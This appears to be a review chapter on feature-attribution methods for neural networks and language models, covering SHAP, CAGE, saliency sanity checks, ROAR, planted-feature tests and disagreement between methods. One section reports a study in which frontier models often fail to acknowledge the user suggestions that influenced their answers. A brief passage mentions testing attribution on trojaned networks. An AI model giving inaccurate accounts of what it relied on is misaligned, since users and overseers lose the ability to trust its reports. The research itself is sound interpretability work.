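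As with tables, much depends on what replaces a missing piece. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead average over every token that could have stood in that position, weighted by how probable the model considers it there. The score of a token is

A = log [p(response | full prompt) / p(response | prompt with that token unknown)].

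They applied this score to 8 models and 7 prompts. Under this formula, a predictable token can never have a high score. If the rest of the prompt makes a token 90 per cent certain, the average in the denominator is at least 0.9 times the numerator, so the score can't exceed log(1/0.9), or about 0.1. "York" in "New York" may therefore score close to zero even if replacing it with "Zealand" would change the whole response. Like conditional SHAP, this method measures what a token adds to the information in the rest of the prompt.

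Language models raise a further difficulty because each token they generate becomes input for the next. A model may work out an intermediate result and base its answer on that instead of going back to the question. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) observe that most methods count only the prompt's direct influence on the answer and omit influence that passes through earlier output. Their method, CAGE, scores how much the prompt and all earlier steps influence each step of the output, then adds up the influence along all paths back to the prompt.

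A prompt contains the sentences "Anna has three boxes of four pencils" and "She gives two pencils away". The model first writes that Anna has 12 pencils and then answers 10. Suppose 60 per cent of the influence on the answer comes from the intermediate step, 30 per cent directly from the second sentence and 10 per cent directly from the first. The intermediate step depends 90 per cent on the first sentence and 10 per cent on the second. If we count only direct influence, the second sentence appears three times as important as the first. Adding the influence that passes through the intermediate step gives the first sentence 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the second 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

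Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. Using school mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, they measured the proportion of necessary sentences that got a fair share of the score, defined as 0.5 to 1.5 times an equal share. When scores were based on replacing one sentence at a time, CAGE raised this proportion from 0.24 to 0.42 on the smaller Llama and from 0.19 to 0.44 on the smaller Qwen. It improved the result in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method. Even with CAGE, scores from replacing sentences gave a fair share to fewer than half of the necessary sentences on average. The measure also assumes that the model made equal use of every sentence a correct solution needs.

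Like Grad-CAM, CAGE sets negative scores to 0, so a prompt sentence that made the answer less likely can look as if it had no effect. CAGE also rescales the influences on each step to sum to 1, even if the prompt hardly mattered. Grad-ELLM, the method Huang and Chan (2026) present in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, also drops negative values. It explains the raw score of each new token by combining gradients with attention, then aggregates the results over the steps of the answer. Huang and Chan also find that some faithfulness tests favour methods with high average scores.

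### Sentences instead of words

Many of these methods score sentences, partly because a long prompt has far fewer sentences than tokens to remove. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, add that a token is ambiguous alone, while a sentence expresses a complete thought. Scoring sentences also solves the "not good" problem when both words are in the same sentence, because the −0.8 goes to the whole sentence and doesn't have to be divided between the words. But redundancy remains a problem when two sentences state the same fact.

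Larger units also give more consistent results across models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares how different language models respond when parts of a passage are missing, using yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. The median agreement between two models' scores was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for single words. The models largely agreed on how strongly a missing sentence disturbed their internal state (r² = 0.86), but much less on whether the disturbance pushed the answer towards yes or no (r² = 0.20).

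This matters for closed commercial models, whose users often see only the output text, not the probabilities or gradients. One workaround is to compute scores on an open model and present them as an explanation of the closed one. Given these figures, this is risky for sentence scores and hard to defend for word scores, even if both models give the same answer.

Rezaee and colleagues instead train a separate network on the closed model's own prompts and responses. It learns which sentences in a prompt go with which sentences in a response, and a second network then picks out the prompt sentences that best match a chosen part of the answer. After training, the method needs no further access to the closed model. They describe the result as observational, not causal. A highlighted sentence fits the pattern of the model's past responses, but nobody has checked whether this answer would change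 without that sentence.

### A model's own statement of what it relied on

A language model can also write that it relied on a certain document or on the user's suggestion. Such a statement may look like an attribution score in words, but the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its answer, not through a separate calculation on the model. Someone therefore has to test whether it is accurate.

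In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) removed a user's suggested answer from the prompt to test whether it had influenced the model. They first gave models a question with the suggestion and asked them to finish with a line naming the information they had relied on, or "none". Then they asked the same question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted the suggested answer but gave it at most once without the suggestion. They counted it as not influential if the model had not adopted that answer, or gave it at least three times without the suggestion.

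Eleven frontier models did poorly, with balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions) ranging from 0.50 to 0.66. A model that always names the suggestion, or never does, scores 0.50. Nine of the models acknowledged only 1 to 31 per cent of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71 per cent, but it also credited 65 per cent of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55 per cent of influential suggestions and credited 23 per cent of those that had made no difference.

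Training can improve these statements. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on their own answers, after correcting the final line to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from a range of 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. The improvement depended heavily on which part of the output the training targeted. When they taught Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part users see.

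The trained models still make mistakes. Across several types of information, Qwen3-8B was wrong in about one case in six. It hardly improved on hints in the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user writes anything. On the harder cases, where the answer agrees with the user's suggestion, its balanced accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.86 overall.

Even a correct "none" means only that the answer would stay the same in the removal test, which can't detect redundant influences. If the model would have given the same answer from its own knowledge, the suggestion counts as not influential, although the model may have used both. For high-stakes decisions, Zhou and colleagues recommend running the model again without each piece of information instead of trusting its statement. If two documents in the prompt contain the same fact, these runs need to include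 one without either document.

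## Testing whether the scores follow the model

Running a model again without one document, patch or column checks a single explanation. A hospital that sees hundreds of heatmaps a day can't do this for each one, so it needs to know beforehand whether the method that produces them works on its model. People often judge this by whether a few maps make sense to them, but that tests whether the maps match their expectations rather than whether they follow the model.

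### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend and gives the judge an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. This may be the worst combination, because the judge will weigh reasons the program never used.

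They argue that a test of faithfulness should not ask people how good an explanation looks, because anyone who could judge whether it is faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue against using answers that people have marked as correct, such as a radiologist's outline, because a method has to explain a model's wrong predictions too.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted punctuation odd, distrust those predictions and make fewer mistakes, although the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning.

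An explanation simplifies the model, so there are always inputs on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, instead of labeling it faithful or unfaithful. Researchers usually test a method by changing the model, the input or the training data and checking whether the scores respond as they should.

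### Randomising the weights

The easiest test to run changes only the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed a heatmap for a trained network, replaced the learned weights with random numbers and computed the heatmap again for the same image. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the two maps should differ. If they don't, the method's map reflects the image rather than the model. An edge detector's output depends only on the image, and it looked strikingly similar to the maps from several popular methods.

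"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting at the output. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map.

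In a slower version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, much as it did for a network trained on the correct labels.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the scores kept their signs. After several rounds of randomisation, a reader could still make out the bird in the photograph, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. If a pixel differs from the baseline by 0.9 and randomisation changes its gradient from +5 to −5, its score changes from 4.5 to −4.5, but an unsigned map shows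 both scores with the same brightness.

Researchers still use this test. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images from its apple classes. The table gives the rank correlation between maps made before and after randomisation for Grad-CAM and for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
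|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its map comes from simple image structure rather than from what the classifier learned. Earlier studies had already found several other reasons why a map might stay the same, though this explanation is a natural one.

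A saliency map may look the same for a trained network and a random one because the right answer is the same for both. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so any sensible map will highlight it, even for a random network that merely responds to ink. They trained a second network to tell whether the bottom half of the digit had been deleted. For this network, the guided backpropagation map of an ordinary digit clearly differed from the map of a random network. This suggests that guided backpropagation failed on the original task partly because of the task itself.

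Another problem is that randomising the top of a network leaves the rest intact. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, kept the first 12 layers of an image network and randomised the others. Their LRP maps ignored the surface of a lake and a stretch of grass before and after randomisation. This is correct, because if the early layers don't respond to a pixel, no later layer can. Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer unchanged. In one such network, ResNet-34, the raw scores for the 1,000 classes after randomising a single layer were clearly correlated with the original scores, and a faithful map should change little when the model changes little.

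The measure of similarity causes trouble as well. Adebayo and colleagues used several, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the factor is about 0.8. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and so, nearly, is the factor. Binder and colleagues prove that, unless the covariance is negative, zero covariance gives the lowest expected value. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore get the best possible result. Plain gradients in deep networks look rather like noise, which may explain part of their success.

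Other measures have the opposite fault. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image model with a built-in heatmap. After full randomisation, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means proportional. But their patch rankings were negatively correlated, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would produce. Smooth maps without negative values can have a high cosine similarity even if they rank the patches differently. For instance, if three patches score 10, 11 and 12 in one map and 12, 11 and 10 in another, the order is reversed but the cosine similarity is 0.99.

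*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) identifies two faults in the test, the order in which layers are randomised and the choice of similarity measure. It develops two revised versions that Hedström and colleagues had introduced in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). Smooth MPRT averages over many samples to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, instead of comparing two maps, on the assumption that a randomised network should produce a disordered map. Both versions were more reliable in the experiments, but they still test only whether the weights affect the map at all.

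Passing the randomisation test is a minimal requirement and doesn't justify trusting a method. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method whose selected regions overlapped by only 0.042 before and after full randomisation. This shows that the method isn't just an edge detector, but the overlap could be equally low if it selected the wrong regions both times. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic, which seems appropriate. A failure is a good reason not to use a map to debug the model tested, since a reader couldn't distinguish the trained network's map from an untrained one's, but it doesn't justify rejecting the method for every model.

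### Removing the top-scored features

Binder and colleagues also compared methods by replacing regions of an image with blurred copies and checking whether the output changed most where the scores were highest. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients in this test, even though guided backpropagation does so badly with random weights.

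For text, the usual versions of this test are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.90 of being favourable, and an attribution method picks out three words as the most important. The checker runs the model on several versions of the review:

| Text given to the model | Probability | Drop from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the top three words | 0.35 | 0.55 (comprehensiveness) |
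| With only the top three words | 0.80 | 0.10 (sufficiency) |
| Without three random words | 0.82 | 0.08 (control) |

High comprehensiveness means the model relied on the three words, and a small sufficiency drop means they were nearly enough by themselves. In some papers a high sufficiency value is good, so each paper's definition is worth checking.

The control measures how much the probability falls when three random words are removed. Removing the top three words lowers it by 0.55, which is 0.47 more than the control's 0.08. A single random draw is a weak control because it may include an important word or consist of "the", "of" and "a". A hundred draws give a range to compare with the 0.55, and drawing only from words similar in kind to the top three makes the comparison stricter.

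A sufficiency test also needs a control, such as the model's output on an empty text. The three words alone give a probability of 0.80, which is an increase of 0.30 if the model gives an empty text 0.50. But if it gives an empty text 0.78, the words add almost nothing, and three random words would probably have scored just as well. When a model strongly favours one answer, the words chosen by any method will look sufficient for that answer.

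Comparing the drops in log-odds is also useful, because probabilities near 0 or 1 can change little even when the log-odds change a lot. In the example, removing the top words lowers the log-odds by 2.8, and removing the random words lowers them by 0.7.

If removing the top words had no more effect than removing random ones, the scores might be wrong, or the review might contain other words with the same meaning. The checker can distinguish these cases by removing more words in order of their scores. If the evidence is redundant, the probability should stay high for a while and then drop sharply, after fewer removals than when words are removed at random. If the probability follows the same curve throughout whether words are removed by score or at random, the ranking carries little information about the model.

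A good result has limits as well. Comprehensiveness depends only on which words are in the top three, so scores of 10, 9 and 8 do as well as scores of 8, 9 and 10. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, describe a measure called fidelity that uses the numbers themselves. It takes many sets S of features, all of the same size, and calculates

corr( Σ scoreᵢ over S, f(x) − f(x with S set to the baseline) ).

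The correlation is close to 1 if sets with higher total scores also produce larger drops when removed. Even this measure does not test the unit of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the correlation unchanged, so a method could have perfect fidelity and still report contributions twice as large as they should be.

The test also favours methods that resemble it, such as occlusion, which scores features by the drop that removing them causes. Kiourti and colleagues make the same complaint about the method GreedyAS, whose designers judged it by the measure it was built to optimise. To compare occlusion with gradients, a checker should use a different kind of replacement in the test from the one used to compute the occlusion scores.

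### Inputs unlike the training data

Using a different replacement helps only partly, because every replacement creates an input unlike the training data. Examples are a photograph with a grey square, a review with words missing from the middle, and a 20-year-old applicant with 25 years in her job. The output may change because the input has lost information, or because the model behaves unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs.

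Very small changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, even when they hide nothing. Kiourti and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.05 in either direction to the pixels of an image, and the network misclassified about half of the altered copies. When the limit rose to 0.06, it misclassified 85 per cent of them. So someone who covers an ear with a grey square and sees the probability fall can't be sure that hiding the ear was the reason.

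The same problem affects methods that compute scores by removing features, such as occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Suppose a network mistakes grey squares for road signs. Covering any part of a street scene with a grey square then raises the network's score for "road sign", so an occlusion map marks that part as evidence against the class. A removal test with the same grey squares will agree with the map, because both measure the effect of the square rather than the importance of what it covers.

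Subtracting the drop from covering random regions removes some of this effect, because covering a random region also makes the image unusual. If covering the top region lowers the log-odds by 1.0 and covering random regions of the same size lowers them by 0.7, only about 0.3 of the drop is specific to the top region. But the comparison is fair only if both alterations make the image equally unusual. Covering one large area in the middle of a face may disrupt a model's output more than covering the same total area in small patches across the sky.

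To make the replacement more natural, Binder and colleagues used blur. An image generator can also fill the gap, or a language model can suggest a different word. But a good generator may restore the evidence. Given a dog's body with the head missing, it will probably paint a dog's head. The classifier's output then hardly changes, and the head looks unimportant. Testing with two or three kinds of replacement is an easy precaution, since a result that appears with only one of them probably comes from the replacement.

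For language models, some researchers have replaced all-or-nothing removal with a softer version, in which a word's score sets the probability of keeping it. A word with a score of 0.9 stays in about nine runs out of ten, and the software sets its vector to zero in the others. The sufficiency result, called Soft-NS, is high if the model's next-token probabilities stay close to those for the full text.

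Huang and Chan found that methods do better on this version when they keep more of the text. A method that gives high scores to many words leaves more of them in place, so the output changes less. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and got a Soft-NS of 0.132. Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and got a worse result, 0.089.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 37 per cent of the words on average. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 53 per cent on average and stay in the same order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and combine the results.

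After the correction, random scores came last of nine methods in average sufficiency on both the Llama and the Mistral model. But in comprehensiveness they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods did better than random only when more than half the words stayed in the text. Huang and Chan can't say whether this is because the models need the context or because the methods rank the most important words wrongly. They also acknowledge that zeroed vectors are still unnatural inputs.

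A more thorough remedy is to train the model on inputs with missing parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all, with a special mask token, and the model learns to reconstruct the originals. The mask thus comes to mean "no information at this position", so replacing a word with it in a removal test gives the model a kind of input it has seen many times.

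The company reports that the model's average benchmark results are within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much computing. It also claims that the model's explanations are faithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn that people should test supposedly interpretable models like any others. Like the scores of Shilpika and colleagues, masking also understates the importance of predictable words, because the model can infer them from the rest of the text.

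Anyone who trains a classifier can use the same technique by hiding random words or patches during training. This doesn't help with a model already in use, because retraining it produces a different model.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They took the pixels that an attribution method scored highest in each training and test image, replaced them with an average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, their unfamiliarity can't explain a drop in accuracy. If its accuracy is much lower than the original network's, the removed pixels must have contained information that the rest of the image lacked.

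The control was again random removal. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, a network retrained with 90 per cent of the pixels randomly blanked out still reached an accuracy of about 64 per cent, compared with 77 per cent on the full images, because photographs contain so much redundant information. Removing the pixels chosen by plain gradients, guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. Removing those chosen by SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad, two methods that combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, lowered it clearly more.

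The objection to ROAR is that it tests the data as much as the model, because it replaces the original model with one retrained on whatever evidence is left. In the earlier example, the model reads only the first of two identical columns, so a method that gives all the credit to that column is right. But when ROAR removes the column and retrains, the new model reads the copy and does just as well, so the column appears not to matter. If a method instead divides the credit equally, ROAR removes both columns and accuracy collapses. ROAR therefore scores this method higher, even though the original model never used the second column.

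Scores do well on ROAR when they are "true to the data", a term Chen and colleagues applied to SHAP. Such scores suit a researcher looking for the parts of a photograph that carry information about the label, but they are of little use to an applicant who wants to know why the lender's present model rejected her.

The shape of the gaps may also reveal the label, as Rong and colleagues pointed out in 2022. If a map follows the outline of a bird precisely, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the new network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, and ROAR scores the method poorly because its map was precise. So a poor result may mean that the scores are wrong, that the evidence was redundant or that the shape of the gap replaced it. A good result is easier to interpret. It means that the removed features carried information about the label that was hard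 to find elsewhere, so an accurate original model probably used them too.

### Planting a feature the model must use

None of these tests compares the scores with a right answer, because nobody knows which features a trained model uses. Researchers can solve this by designing the training data so that only one feature is useful.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), by Zhou, Booth and colleagues, does this for images by changing both the labels and the pictures. The experimenter assigns each label by coin toss, so that nothing in the original photograph can predict it, and then adds a visible change, such as a watermark, that goes with the new label. Without the watermark, no model would be right more than half the time on new pictures, so a network that is right 95 per cent of the time must be using it. A faithful map should therefore put most of its score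 on the watermark, and certainly a larger share than the watermark's share of the area. Zhou, Booth and colleagues tested image heatmaps, attention weights, and models that select a passage of text as the reason for their answer, and found deficiencies in all three.

The coin toss makes the answer certain. If an experimenter instead adds watermarks to ordinary photographs of cats and dogs and keeps their real labels, a network can combine the watermark with fur and ears, and nobody knows how much of the score each should get. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues had this weakness, but it also included networks trained with an uninformative watermark, a control that most planted-feature tests lack.

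Yona and Greenfeld put two small photographs side by side, one from a group that included espresso and bananas and the other from a group that included baboons and payphones. They trained a network to name only the object from the first group, which it did with about 77 per cent accuracy. The maps from both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon, while the maps of an untrained network highlighted both. This is strong evidence against the view that guided backpropagation is only an edge detector, since the baboon has edges too. However, Yona and Greenfeld illustrate the result with example maps and don't measure how often it holds.

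It is hard to measure how well an attribution method works. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) tested 16 methods on networks with trojans, which are planted triggers that make a network give a certain answer whenever they appear. Each method's score was the average distance between its maps and the correct maps, which have 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only the occlusion method of Zeiler and Fergus consistently beat a blank map with 0 everywhere.

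A map can do worse than a blank map in this comparison and still be useful. If the trigger covers 2 per cent of the image, a blank map is wrong by 1 there and correct everywhere else, so its average error is 0.02. A map with 0.5 on the trigger and 0.05 everywhere else has an average error of 0.01 + 0.049 = 0.059, nearly three times as large. Yet any reader would spot the trigger, because it is ten times as bright as its surroundings. For someone looking for shortcuts, ranking the trigger first matters more than scoring the rest of the image at exactly 0.

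With text, a planted feature can be a made-up word, and the natural measure is how highly a method ranks it. Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted artificial tokens into film reviews and other texts so that the tokens determined the label. In the simplest design, one token means "favourable" and another "unfavourable". In harder ones, a token counts only if another is present, or the label depends on the order of two tokens. After confirming that the model had learned the rule, they checked whether each method ranked these tokens at the top.

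They tested four families of methods (gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LIME) on recurrent models, an older type, and on BERT, a transformer. Some of the most popular settings did poorly even on the simplest rule, and the best choice depended on the model and the rule. The results also depended on details such as how the software combines the scores within a token's vector. It is also hard to pick a best method from other benchmarks. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same data have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is the most faithful.

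A method that finds a planted token may still miss a real shortcut. Planted features tend to be small and conspicuous, while a real one may be a slight difference in contrast between two hospitals' X-ray machines. The absence of a planted feature can also affect the prediction. If a watermark means "dog", a network may label a picture "cat" because it has no watermark, and no pixel in that picture is the right one to highlight. Finally, the test uses a network trained with the planted feature rather than the one in use, although the two can have the same design and share most of their training data.

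Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model, using the kind of shortcut that the tester is worried about. For example, a hospital that suspects its model relies on the markers in the corners of X-rays could train a copy on images whose labels depend only on such a marker. If the copy's heatmaps don't highlight the marker, the hospital can't conclude that the original model ignores the markers just because its heatmaps don't highlight them.

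## What to do when methods or runs disagree

Tests of faithfulness rarely show that one method is best, so analysts often run several. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution scores at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. A conflict can come from the methods, random sampling, the input or the model, and each source has its own check.

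### Measuring disagreement

Nearly all the interviewees thought raw scores from different methods can't be compared, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs, and Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these comparisons.

Suppose one method ranks five columns of a loan application 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by the size of their scores, and another ranks the same columns 2, 1, 5, 3, 4. The ranks differ by 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. With d for these differences and n for the number of columns, Spearman's rank correlation is

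1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8)/(5 × 24) = 0.6.

The first method's top three are columns 1, 2 and 3, and the second method's are columns 2, 1 and 4, so they share two columns. Suppose the methods also give column 2 opposite signs but agree on the signs of all the others.

| Measure | What it counts | Value here | Average for random ranks and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both lists contain | 0.67 | 0.60 |
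| Rank agreement | The same, but only in the same position | 0 | 0.20 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top-three columns with the same sign | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same column, position and sign | 0 | 0.10 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over chosen columns | 0.60 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of column pairs in the same order | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With only five columns, sharing two of the top three is barely better than chance. The correlation of 0.6 is also weak evidence of agreement, because about one in six pairs of random rankings of five columns has a correlation that high or higher. The measures also ignore how close the scores are. Two columns that score 0.51 and 0.50 may swap places without changing a reader's conclusions.

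### How often methods disagree, and how people choose

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They used two tables, a collection of news texts and a set of photographs. The tables were COMPAS, with seven columns about criminal defendants, and German Credit, with 20 columns about loan applicants.

On COMPAS, the methods agreed most on which columns belong in the top five, partly because any two sets of five columns out of seven share at least three. They agreed much less on the order of the columns. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, possibly because its 20 columns allow many more orderings.

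For the news texts, two methods rarely put the same words in the same positions among their top 11, and rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, agreement depended on which features the methods scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

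In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers, data scientists and engineers five pairs of conflicting charts each for the COMPAS network. For each pair of methods, they used the defendant on whom the two rankings correlated best, yet participants judged that the charts mostly or completely disagreed in 68 per cent of responses. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7 per cent of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7 per cent. Their main reasons were that one method had a better theory or a newer paper (33 per cent), that one chart matched their intuition (32 per cent), or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23 per cent).

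Fourteen participants said they met such conflicts in their own work. Seven settled them by personal rules such as ease of use or good documentation, five had no way of settling them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's often-repeated figure that 86 per cent had no principled approach therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

### Methods that answer different questions

On the two tables, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This happened even for logistic regression, so model complexity can't fully explain the disagreement.

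Methods can disagree because they measure different quantities. For the linear model f = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, with input (1, 10) and a baseline of zeros, the gradient gives 2 and 0.5. These are rates of change, and they rank the first column higher. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all give 2 and 5. These are contributions relative to the baseline, and they rank the second column higher. Multiplying the gradient by each column's difference from the baseline converts the first pair of scores into the second, and an analyst can try this before reporting a conflict.

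*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends this to curved models and shows that eight common methods all fit a linear function to the model, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input, and the plain gradient is its limit as the noise shrinks to zero. Integrated Gradients scales the whole input down towards zero. LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion switch features on and off.

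For example, let f = x² and x = 1. The gradient is 2, which predicts that raising x by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the output, close to the true 0.21. But it also predicts that lowering x to 0 reduces the output by 2, when the true drop is 1. Integrated Gradients gives a slope of 1, which predicts that drop exactly but only about half the true increase for the small step. More generally, Han and colleagues prove that however well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the nearest linear function.

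Tests of the explanations can disagree too. On a network that predicts life expectancy, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the test replaced columns with zeros, while gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added random noise. A test can therefore settle a disagreement only if it changes the input in the way the reader cares about.

Han and colleagues recommend gradients or SmoothGrad for continuous data, because these recover the weights of a linear model. That is good advice for someone who wants rates of change, but an applicant asking why her risk is above average needs each weight multiplied by her difference from the average on that feature. Their account also leaves out Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, which don't work by fitting a linear function to the model.

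Sarpong and Commey give a short protocol for the comparison. The reader first checks that both methods explain the same output and score the same features. The reader then compares their baselines and how they treat absent features, including whether a SHAP program uses the interventional or the conditional version. Finally, the reader measures each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps, and treats any difference that these checks don't explain as a real disagreement.

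### Noise from sampling

Because LIME and many SHAP programs use random sampling, two runs on the same model and input can give different scores. In the two-feature example f = 2a + b + 3ab, the exact Shapley values of 3.5 and 2.5 are averages over the two orders in which the features can be added. A program that samples ten orders at random will rank b above a in about one run in six. With 100 orders, this happens in fewer than one run in a thousand.

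The check is to repeat the calculation, say 20 times with new random seeds, and report the average and spread. To test whether one column outranks another, it is better to record the difference between their scores in each run than to compare their separate spreads, because their errors are linked. In this example, an order that gives *a* too much always gives *b* too little. If the spread is too wide, using four times as many samples will roughly halve it. A narrow spread shows only that the score is repeatable, since a badly chosen baseline gives the same misleading score every time.

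Sampling noise can explain little of the disagreement Krishna and colleagues found, because they increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing noticeably. For COMPAS, they ran Kernel SHAP on all 128 groups of columns, which makes its scores exact.

### Small changes to the input

Two X-rays that look identical to a doctor can get different heatmaps. Stability tests usually change an input slightly, recompute the scores and count a large difference against the attribution method. Kiourti and colleagues argue that this confuses instability in the method with instability in the model, because the small change may also have altered the model's output. If a barely visible change makes a network switch from "pneumonia" to "healthy", the heatmap should change too, and the fault is in the network.

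They therefore compare only inputs that are close together and get nearly the same output:

|F(x) − F(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ,

where F is the raw score of the predicted class, x̃ is the altered input, and δ and ρ are limits chosen in advance. A method is stable if its scores differ little, on average, across such inputs. To find them, Kiourti and colleagues train a small image generator for each picture.

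They tried this on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained network for each. The usual sensitivity test ranked the methods differently for the two networks. On the colour photographs, Integrated Gradients came last for the good network but fourth for the bad one. The new measure gave the same order for both, as it should if it measures the method rather than the network. But "nearly the same output" was a loose condition. The published examples use δ = 5, and raising a class's raw score by 5 multiplies its odds by about 148 if the other classes' scores stay the same.

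A model can also give similar inputs the same output for different reasons. Suppose f is the larger of a and b. The inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) both give an output of 1, but the gradient assigns all the importance to a for the first and to b for the second. The scores jump because the model has switched from one feature to the other. A more stable method would hide this switch, and a map that never changed would be perfectly stable but useless. In the experiments by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity when they removed features.

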